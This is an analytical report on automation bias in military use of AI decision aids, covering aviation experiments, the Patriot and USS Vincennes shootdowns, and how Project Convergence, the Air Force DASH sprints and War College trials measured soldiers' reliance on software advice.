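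Rank is only one possible cause of this difference, because the two groups also differ in age, length of service and the technology they grew up with. People may also be familiar with a technology without understanding it. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's podcast transcript *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warned that people who grow up with a technology may be less critical of it than they should be. Horowitz and Kahn's survey offers some support. Greater familiarity with AI raised the predicted chance of switching from 19% to a peak of 29%, while higher quiz scores raised it only from 22% to 25%.

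Senior officers may still use AI despite their lower trust in it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems that they do not trust. In the podcast he attributed this to a widespread belief among military leaders that AI will change the course of wars and that the armed forces must adopt it to stay ahead. An officer who doubts a system but expects to have to use it may rely on it as much as one who trusts it.

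Surveys outside the United States have the same limitation. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 about the ethical acceptability of AI and cyber warfare. The students were serving officers, but the survey only collected their opinions and gave them no advice to follow.

### Experienced pilots and two-person crews

Most research on what experienced people do when automation fails comes from aviation. In the icing simulator, trained pilots given wrong advice did worse than pilots with no aid. In an experiment Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported in 1998, pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Professional experience did not prevent either kind of error.

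The researchers also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, and this made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. A sense of responsibility may have made them check, or careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

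When explaining their decisions, some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, usually cues they would have expected to find. An officer who accepts a false label might likewise sincerely say that the other readings confirmed it, so interviews after an incident are weak evidence that anyone checked those readings.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its directives when other information contradicted them (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In the group's work with professional pilots, crews also made these errors despite explicit instructions to verify what the automation did.

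The students in the first cockpit experiment missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to report. Two such people checking independently would both miss an event only about 17% of the time. If a crew does no better than one person, its members must be missing mostly the same events. Both may be relying on the aid to alert them, or each may assume that the other is watching the gauges.

### What rank might add

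A commander's staff can fail in the same way, since ten officers reading the same label on the same screen provide only one independent check. A junior officer who doubts the label may also hesitate to contradict a superior who has already accepted it. These effects of hierarchy are plausible, but experiments on two-person crews don't test them.

Large, trained crews can also reject correct information. Kahn and her co-authors cite the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion because, in their account, its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an airliner.

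Senior officers can also decide how their staff use the software. If they order operators to accept every label above a certain score, the operators will follow wrong labels even if they distrust them. Kahn and her co-authors point out that the fault would then lie with the organisation's procedures rather than with an individual operator's bias. They suggest studying this in experiments with teams.

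Commanders who expect to answer for a mistaken strike may check the evidence more carefully, as the pilots who felt accountable did. Or they may agree with an approved system because overruling it would be harder to defend. In Lushenko's survey, officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted it 0.14 points more on the 0-to-1 scale, though the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. He suggests that political approval might help shield commanders from blame.

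There is little evidence on the effect of long experience with one particular system, as distinct from rank. The cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* had known their adviser for three months, but no comparison group had met it only that day, so the study cannot show whether familiarity made the adviser more or less persuasive.

No published experiment appears to have given serving colonels or generals machine advice containing deliberate errors and measured how much of it they followed. Lushenko's war college officers were senior enough but only rated descriptions. The experiments on Israeli personnel's strike decisions tested people in service but compared their willingness to act on human and machine intelligence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend that researchers next test groups including non-commissioned officers, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers.

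Such an experiment would also have to measure each officer's accuracy without the aid. To isolate the effect of accountability, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the officers that they would have to justify each decision to a superior. Recruiting enough officers would be difficult. If each officer saw only one wrong recommendation, so that it came as a surprise, researchers would need about 175 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 8% and 18%. The total of 350 is more than three times the number Lushenko recruited from two war colleges.

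## Training, procedures and unit practice

Although an armed service cannot give a new operator twenty years of experience, it can decide which failures the operator encounters in training, when the software's advice appears and who must agree before a missile launches. Each of these measures either takes time or leads operators to reject some good advice.

### Meeting failures in training

The simplest measure is a warning. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the life-support simulation described earlier to compare a warning alone with a warning plus direct experience of failure. All 24 engineering students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the test, the aid missed two of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last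 one.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The warning alone did little, since four in five students who had only the warning overlooked the first silent failure. Experience made a large difference, but it also led students to do about a third more checking while nothing was wrong. The groups had about a dozen people each, so the percentages are rough.

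The training did not make people less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment by the same Berlin group had found the reverse pattern. False diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them check more when the aid gave no alert. People seem to learn which function fails, which Lee and See call specificity. This is sensible, but an air-defence crew that has practised only with mislabelled tracks may still overlook a track that the software never labels.

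The gap between the groups closed at the second missed fault, because by then the warned group had also experienced a failure. Operators can safely experience that first failure in a simulator, but at an air-defence site the first track they miss may be a missile that hits their unit.

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 88 engineering students used a diagnostic aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and later gave everyone a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students (20%) who had not seen the early failure followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (5%) who had. The early failure also raised the share of necessary readings that students opened from 92.0% to 97.4%, but did not significantly increase the time they spent checking. After the early failure, students' trust in the aid took about 20 correct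 diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking at a high rate throughout.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, so more checking would not have prevented every error. The researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked what the readings had shown, and four of the five could not correctly say. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower.

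Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support this conclusion for instructions. It looks too strong for training that includes real failures, although that training was tested only hours after it was given, and a crew may wait months for the automation's first real error.

A drop in errors on wrong advice does not establish that the training is worthwhile, because operators may also reject more correct advice. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and that training cuts the share of wrong labels followed from 20% to 5%. That prevents seven or eight errors. If the same training makes operators reject one more of every hundred correct labels, it adds nine or ten errors. A commander who considers a downed airliner nine times worse than a missed attacker would still accept the trade, but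 one who weighs the two errors equally would not. The risk is real, because students in the camouflaged-soldier experiments came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them make errors.

### Answering first and answering for the result

Another way to make people look at the evidence is to hide the advice until they have given their own answer. The console can then flag every disagreement for a second look. In the earlier worked example, the 360 disagreements include 105 of the aid's 150 errors, so the procedure would flag 70% of the errors.

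The procedure would also send 255 correct labels for a second look. At five seconds for each first answer and eight for each second look, it takes about 131 minutes per 1,000 tracks. That is a light load when spread over a quiet week, but if twelve tracks appear within a minute, the first answers alone take the whole minute.

Answering before seeing advice does not ensure that people stand by a correct answer. Participants in Holbrook's and Hua's experiments answered first and still often accepted wrong advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so the results cannot show how much worse that would have been. In both experiments the image was gone by the time participants reconsidered, which suggests that people need fresh evidence when they review their answers.

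The evidence that accountability helps professionals is weaker than one might expect, since it made no significant difference to the pilots in the earlier study by Mosier and colleagues. Its effect also depends on which errors people must answer for. The commander in the earlier examples counts a wrongful shot as 9 units of harm and a missed attacker as 1, so the threshold for firing is a 90% probability that the track is hostile. An operator who expects a reprimand for a wrongful shot, and none for a miss, may count the shot as 18, which raises the threshold to about 95%. If 100 tracks each have a 93% probability of being hostile, this operator will hold fire, which on average does 93 units of harm by the commander's values, whereas firing would do 63.

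Recent military work has mostly proposed training or measured whether AI tools are useful. Less of it has tested ways to get people to check them. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without a proprietary AI tool, to see what it added to intelligence analysis. *Bias Vs. Bots* describes an exercise for officers based on a fictional operation with disrupted and distorted information. Horowitz told Defense One that the West Point results suggest training against automation bias could work, though the study did not test training.

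### Patriot in 2003

*Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the US Army has made these choices for its Patriot crews over many years, and what resulted. Its author, John Hawley, is an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6).

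Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where radar tracks are more cluttered and ambiguous, and early studies found its software unreliable in unusual situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. The Army took this as a success and came to rely on the mode. It also reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper.

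During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

Commanders responded by having units put their launchers on standby to force a second look before firing. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order allowed them to fire. An interceptor launched at the false track and found the F-18 while searching for its target.

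The extra step failed because the same words could mean "prepare" or "fire" depending on the batteries' mode, and the officer either didn't know the mode or forgot it. An extra step protects people only if it requires a separate judgement about the track, and officers would naturally give this order before making that judgement.

Hawley traces the errors to training and to a change in the operator's job, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe in *The Human Side of Automation* as a move from operating the system to supervising it. A supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but needs to know more, because stepping in at the right time requires understanding how the software reaches its conclusions. The general who asked for Hawley's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and even motivated people struggle to watch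 a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Simulator sessions can maintain manual skills, but they cannot include faults that nobody has anticipated.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to stop the second engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He is an involved witness whose own warning had come true, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Army board criticised "rote drills", and a 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a chain of human and machine failures that included Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software.

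After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the war, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This correction created a new risk, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, though by luck no more came.

### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis combat system does much the same job from warships. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that the two services developed opposite habits in using similar systems.

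| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Automatic mode is mostly all or nothing | Crews can switch on separate rules for identifying tracks, clearing clutter and firing |
| Guidance | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 | The crew's decisions come before the system's |
| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the system's classification | Several qualified sailors take part, and can identify tracks by hand even in an automatic mode |
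| Training | Critics found it too short and based on rote drills | A 1991 manual calls it never-ending and warns that identification equipment may fail |

Aegis crews can still make fatal mistakes. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew reported it as military. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the warship USS Stark a year earlier.

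Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against automation, but the label fits only loosely. They also write that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, so the crew may not have taken in the readings they are said to have rejected. The Vincennes crew look more like the Berlin students who opened the nitrogen reading and remembered the value they expected, although the crew's expectation came from the battle rather than the machine. Telling such a crew to trust the system more would not help if they believe they are already reporting what it shows, and telling them to trust it less could make matters worse, because the system's data were the best evidence that the aircraft was harmless.

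### Rules that require deference

None of this evidence is experimental. The Army and the Navy faced different threats in different places, and no one tested the Navy's training on Patriot crews. The Aegis manual that Kahn and colleagues quote was written three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show how that crew had trained. Investigators also knew how each case ended, which makes the clues seem more obvious than they were at the time.

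Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003. Treated as a sample, 2 in 11 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 52%. The proportion also does not measure over-reliance, because it leaves out every false track that a crew correctly refused to engage.

The cases show that procedures can lead a crew to err, which experiments on individuals would miss. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a wrong label, a default that favoured automatic operation, drills that rewarded speed and rules that permitted the shot. A crew with no bias towards machines could easily have fired too, by following orders. An experiment would count that shot as a commission error, but training the crew to be sceptical would not change the rules that permitted it.

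Navy rules could have a similar effect. The 1991 manual acknowledges that the equipment used to query an aircraft's identity may be faulty, but it requires the crew to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A sailor who follows this rule may fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder while knowing that the silence proves little. The rule reflects an earlier decision about which error is worse, so any objection to that decision should be directed at the manual.

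Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations review such policies whenever the technology changes. The Patriot case suggests also reviewing them when the targets change, because the Army gained confidence in the system against Scuds and remained confident when operating it among many friendly aircraft.

The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and began teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley reported that training had not become much longer and that soldiers still left the job before they had mastered it. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

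## What Project Convergence and other service experiments measured

The tests of new Patriot software went wrong when events departed from the script, so field experiments with whole units should be a good way to see whether people catch a machine's mistakes. The US Army's largest such experiment, Project Convergence, has brought together new sensors, weapons, networks and AI tools since 2020. The Air Force and the Army War College run smaller events. Organisers publish how fast the software works and how much it produces. The official and press accounts discussed here don't include a count of how often people accepted, overrode or corrected the software's advice, although the services collected data that might yield one.

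### Project Convergence from 2020 to 2025

The first Project Convergence took place in September 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Its best-known AI tool, FIRESTORM, recommended which weapon should attack each target and kept the shared map up to date. Ten operators in a small warehouse could quickly review and approve its recommendations, according to C4ISRNet's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure*. With FIRESTORM, experimental networks and satellite sensors, the Army cut the time from detecting a target to passing it to a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

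Two attacks failed on the final day, but neither failure came from bad advice. A drone's glide bomb missed after a network connection dropped, and an artillery shell landed but did not explode. Army officials admitted that the AI was still brittle, although they had used more than 3.5 million images of tanks and other vehicles to train it. C4ISRNet does not report how many recommendations the operators saw, how many they refused or whether any were wrong. If the 20 seconds included the operators' approval, they had less time per target than Lavender's operators reportedly took at their fastest.

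Capstone 5, in March and April 2025, was much larger. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force rehearsed taking back Fort Irwin, a training base in California's Mojave Desert, from an imaginary enemy. A parallel mission linked forces from Hawaii to Japan, the Philippines and Australia. According to Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin*, the main software task was to combine data from separate systems on one display that every command centre could see at once.

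That display is a status aid, and because it is shared, a false track on it misleads every headquarters at the same time. Defense One quotes officers who were pleased that the data came together, but it mentions no attempt to plant a false track and see how long it stayed on the display.

### The new command network and Ivy Sting

The Army calls the system behind the shared display Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The Army demonstrated an early version at Capstone 4 in 2024, and soldiers ran a "proof of principle" with NGC2 at Capstone 5 (Heininger, 2025, *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, divides NGC2 into four layers: the radios and satellites that carry data, the computers that store and process it, a common store of data, and the applications that soldiers use (*Army Modernization*, 2026). The Army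 hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032.

The 4th Infantry Division developed NGC2 through five exercises called Ivy Sting. At Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025, it used a test version of an artillery tool to gather target information quickly, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Ivy Sting 2 added AI that recognises targets. The division had spent a week training the models on "hulks", the old vehicles that its gunners shoot at on the range. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that when the AI identified a hulk as a tank, the identification generated a fire mission. He also said the AI did well on single targets and that later tests would show it several at once, ExecutiveGov reported.

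Heininger (2025) explains in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the models nominate targets from sensor data, and the commander reviews the information and decides whether to order the fire mission. These decisions could be counted, but the article doesn't report how many targets the models nominated, how many the commander refused, or how many false nominations the commander approved. False nominations may have been rare, because the models had been trained on the same kind of vehicle they had to find, on the same range.

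The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote a detailed report on the Ivy Sting held in January and February 2026. According to GAO's summary, the report found progress in AI applications, successful data sharing with allies, adequate hardware, and communications that held up, although the event did not fully stress them. The summary contains no measure of reliance, but the full report includes users' observations and may have more information on it.

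*4ID successfully tests new technology to triage and evacuate Soldiers* (Brim, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes wearable sensors, tested at the same event, that help medics decide which casualties to treat first. A medic who passed over a badly wounded soldier because the sensor showed normal readings would be making an omission error. In an exercise with simulated casualties, the organisers could count such errors exactly.

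The last step before Capstone 6 was Ivy Mass in May 2026, when the division moved from Fort Carson to Piñon Canyon, another training area in Colorado. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* calls Ivy Mass a "risk reduction exercise", meaning it was intended to find and fix problems before Capstone 6.

### Capstone 6

Capstone 6 ran for ten days in July 2026 at Fort Irwin. It was the largest Project Convergence so far, with over 9,700 participants, according to *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026). The 4th Infantry Division fought alongside British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand troops against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at the base. The organisers allowed more "free play" than in earlier events, which they had strictly controlled. Soldiers tried more than 90 technologies, and NGC2 alone included more than 40 applications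 for planning, drone operations, tracking and other jobs.

One of the tools being tested was COA-GPT, which uses language models to draft courses of action. Leaders at different headquarters can direct it by drawing on a shared map. The paper that introduced it, *COA-GPT* (2024), tested it in a military version of the video game StarCraft II, where it produced sound plans faster than an expert human and competing algorithms. The test did not examine how planners respond to a bad plan. A U.S. Army article, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), says that COA-GPT's developers wanted soldiers' feedback from Capstone 6, but reports none.

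Ellis told reporters that the common picture was what had "really worked", because it showed where his soldiers were and where the division perceived the enemy to be (Axios, *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). The enemy symbols showed only the division's perception, and a commander can act faster on a symbol whether or not it is in the right place.

*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how more than 100 assessors recorded results, which analysts used to rate how mature each technology was. Field staff from the Army Test and Evaluation Command gathered soldiers' comments and matched them with system logs. If a soldier reported a buggy application, evaluators looked in the logs for the reason, a spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn*. Other observers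 recorded what soldiers had learned, including how many batteries to carry.

This method works well for faults that soldiers notice. Someone who accepts a false label without noticing has nothing to report, so evaluators would find that error only by searching the logs. Suppose the software nominates 400 targets, of which 30 are false, and commanders approve 350 of the sound nominations and 22 of the false ones. The over-reliance rate is 73% (22 of 30), but soldiers' comments would lead evaluators only to the eight false nominations that somebody caught. The 93% acceptance rate (372 of 400) would look like a sign of a good tool.

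Evaluators could not calculate the 73% from the logs alone, because they must also know which targets were false. The Army should know this for part of Capstone 6, since its simulation team generated many of the units that appeared on the network.

After the event, the Test and Evaluation Command told DefenseScoop that the Army was still working on the results and had nothing to share yet. The Army had already announced on 29 July that NGC2 was ready to scale. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized". Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that by October the service was delivering NGC2 to I Corps, which commands forces in the Indo-Pacific, and had awarded nine companies $93.6 million to write more applications. GAO's two recommendations in August concerned the schedule and the cost.

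Most of what is known about soldiers' reactions comes from reporters at Fort Irwin. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reported that soldiers liked the live location tracking and certain AI-backed applications. They complained about overheating hardware, lost connections and applications that did not show all the data they needed. Some kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). A backup makes sense for a device that drops its connection, so the whiteboards are not necessarily a sign of distrust. A map that soldiers draw from their own reports also gives them an independent check on the screen.

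Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets from drone video themselves and decided which ones to strike, though some of the drones could track a target automatically. None of those interviewed said that the drone they tested was connected to NGC2. In the clearest case of a fault being caught, security software rather than a soldier detected an application behaving oddly and quarantined it, in testing before the event or during it, Axios reported.

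### The Air Force's sprints

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are closer in design to a laboratory study. Software developers quickly build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, use them on set problems. Three sprints took place in and around Las Vegas in 2025. The Air Force claimed that in the first, AI made planning seven times faster without making more mistakes than humans.

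DASH 2, in July, dealt with one decision, choosing a weapon for an identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work unaided and then wrote software to help them. In the final demonstrations, unaided crews competed with crews using the software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made a recommendation in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than unaided crews, with accuracy "on par" with people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

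The 6,000 solutions work out to about 300 per problem. At eight seconds each, one person would need more than 13 hours to read them all. Crews can't have done that, so they must have used some shortcut, such as taking the option at the top of the list, and the quality of their decisions depended on it. A study of reliance would record how they chose. The Air Force's human performance researchers collected data on the operators' performance, their workload and how they worked with the tools, but the published account gives no figures from it.

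### Plans that looked right

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force team behind the sprints, gave a more cautious account of DASH 2 that September. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

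An officer could check that the weapon suits the target and that the aircraft can carry it, and still approve that plan, because the flaw is apparent only if the officer also considers cloud cover. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "checks and balances", and concluded that a human would have to confirm the plans for the foreseeable future.

Such errors might be hard to catch because many of them can share a cause. According to official figures, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid at one point, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, which means that one flaw produced most of the errors. If that flaw was a missing rule about the weather, then on a cloudy day every infrared option would be wrong in the same way, and comparing the options with each other would not reveal the error.

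Neither Claude's remarks nor the official account makes clear who found the bad plans. If the crews rejected them as they worked, DASH 2 is evidence that people caught subtle errors. If evaluators found them while scoring the results, some crews may have accepted them. The Air Force's "on par" claim and Claude's warning can both be true, since human plans contain errors too.

### The 97% and the 48%

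In DASH 3, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain developed whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. Software could produce plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

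The comparison sets the best machine against typical human performance, and nobody has reported results for the average tool or the best human team. Selecting the top scorer also slightly overstates how good that tool is. If six equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and 80% of their plans were viable in the long run, the top score would be about 89% by chance. Luck of that size would not explain a gap of 49 points, but the gap between ordinary tools and good staff could be much smaller.

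Col. John Ohlund, who led the project, listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the developers of the winning tool first reformatted the data and translated the text for it. People forgot material from the briefing under pressure. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

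The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the tools had learned to avoid the infrared mistake of two months earlier.

Even taken at face value, the figures measure only how good the plans were before anyone decided whether to use them. Measuring over-reliance would require showing the remaining 3%, along with the weaker tools' failures, to an officer who could accept or reject them. The 48% gives some reason to worry that officers would approve flawed plans, since someone who forgets a missile's range when writing a plan may also miss that mistake when reading one.

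Henley writes that trust in the AI "steadily increased" during DASH 3, but supports this with only one participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen. She began as a sceptic and found some of the outputs to be "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Her trust seems to have grown while she could see that the plans were imperfect, which is a better sign than trust in a tool that never visibly fails. However, the evidence is her recollection, with no questionnaire or record of what she changed. Ohlund added that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but the organisers were monitoring for them, so this doesn't test whether operators would have noticed any.

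Operators sometimes override AI in military tests. The War Zone reports that when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits some years ago, at least one pilot switched his off because he was convinced it would endanger him. The article does not report whether he was right, so this could be a case of good judgement or of algorithm aversion.

The same Las Vegas unit held a larger event, Capstone 2025, that November. Four US services took part with British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand personnel, and used Maven and related Palantir tools to replan missions and match weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* describes progress in passing data between the services' systems but gives no figures for how people used the tools' advice.

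### Language models at the War College

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, has published numbers that are less impressive but observations that are more useful. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, draw on trials in which officers planned with Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The officers came from theatre armies, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region.

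An early trial with the staff of US Army North found that language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember material beyond a certain length. Models have improved a great deal since, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge, but the findings about how people behaved are likely to stay relevant for longer.

On 18 July 2025 a team on the Theater Army Staff Course played a wargame set in the Pacific. Because of the earlier trial, the organisers discouraged the team from using the AI, Donovan, at the start. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed, and built on the result. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and about 30 minutes into play the players realised that it could not work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

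This is the only event here for which anyone has described a person deferring to advice that was known to be wrong. It also shows that the error was caught and how long that took. Another explanation is that any early plan would have anchored the team, whatever its source. Planners also cling to their own first ideas, and no second team received a flawed plan from a human colleague for comparison.

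Two weeks earlier, new Army strategists had written policy proposals in response to an imagined Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not simply accept it. But they left out Taiwan, and the AI never raised it. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that such models cannot reason beyond their data. It is weaker evidence that the students relied too much on the AI. The AI may not have caused the omission, because the lead instructor remarked that students' proposals had been neglecting Taiwan ever since it dropped out of the news. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

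### What each event reported

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls current experiments with AI in wargames "weakly instrumented". The company wants the military to adopt such tools more widely, but the complaint is fair. Better measurement is possible in the field, since the Picatinny laboratory collected trust data from 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Participants | Measures reported | Measures missing from the accounts |
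|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence 2020 | Ten Army operators at the command screens | Sensor-to-weapon time cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds; two failed attacks | Recommendations refused; wrong ones approved |
| Capstone 5, March–April 2025 | Five US services and allied partners | Officers' comments on data sharing | Errors on the shared display and whether anyone noticed |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Air Force battle managers | Planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than humans | Acceptance, override and trust |
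| DASH 2, July 2025 | Battle managers with tools from seven teams | Speed, number of options, accuracy "on par"; subtle errors in some plans | How crews chose among options; who caught the errors; figures for workload and teaming |
| War College games, July 2025 | A theatre army staff team; new Army strategists | One player's deference to a flawed plan; about 30 minutes to notice the flaw | Number of wrong recommendations; a comparison group; trust scores |
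| DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British operators | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of human plans; one participant's growing trust | Results for the other tools; bad plans accepted; trust scores |
| Air Force Capstone, November 2025 | Four US services and four allies | Progress in linking systems | Acceptance, override and trust |
| Ivy Sting and Ivy Mass, September 2025–May 2026 | 4th Infantry Division | Network and data performance; the commander's view that AI did well on single targets | Nominations refused; false nominations approved |
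| Capstone 6, July 2026 | Over 9,700 US and allied participants | Soldiers' and commanders' comments; faults in heat and connectivity | Acceptance, override and trust; the evaluators' results |

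## What exercises built to succeed can show about trust

None of these accounts gives the rate at which people accepted wrong advice, perhaps partly because the events produced little of it. A success-oriented exercise can come about without anyone meaning to deceive. *The Practice of Military Experimentation* (McCue, 2003), a handbook from the Center for Naval Analyses, offers a way to recognise one. An experiment can turn out in more than one way, and the experimenters normally decide beforehand what each outcome would mean. An event with only one possible outcome is a demonstration. By that standard, a test of trust in which every recommendation is sound is also a demonstration.

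### How organisers remove the chance of failure

McCue, who spent four years as an analyst at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, lists twelve obstacles to good military experiments, including fear of failure, an emphasis on winning, reliance on participants' opinions, and observers who grow too sympathetic to the troops they are watching. At the final event in one series, observers walked ahead of the troops to find the tripwires for them.

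Money is one source of pressure. In 2020, retired Army lieutenant general Thomas Spoehr warned in Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence* that the success of the first event could spoil later ones. As an experiment attracts more money and attention, he argued, organisers are more tempted to settle the results in advance to avoid embarrassment and win support for their budget. He advised the Army to admit only the people and systems needed to answer specified questions. By 2026, soldiers at Capstone 6 were trying more than 90 technologies.

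McCue's worry applies to the 2020 exercise at Yuma, where, according to C4ISRNet, military leaders, reporters, foreign officers and legislative staff were in the warehouse where ten operators approved the AI's recommendations. He had heard colleagues argue that important visitors need a good show because they represent next year's funding, though in his experience such visitors can usually tell a show from an experiment.

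The makers of a system often attend exercises and repair it on the spot. In one Marine Corps trial, a laser device for locating targets did not work until the manufacturer's representative spent a few minutes on it. McCue defends the repair because the team could then measure the device's accuracy. At Yuma, engineers rewrote code throughout the event. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but it weakens any finding about trust, because soldiers in combat won't have the maker there to repair it.

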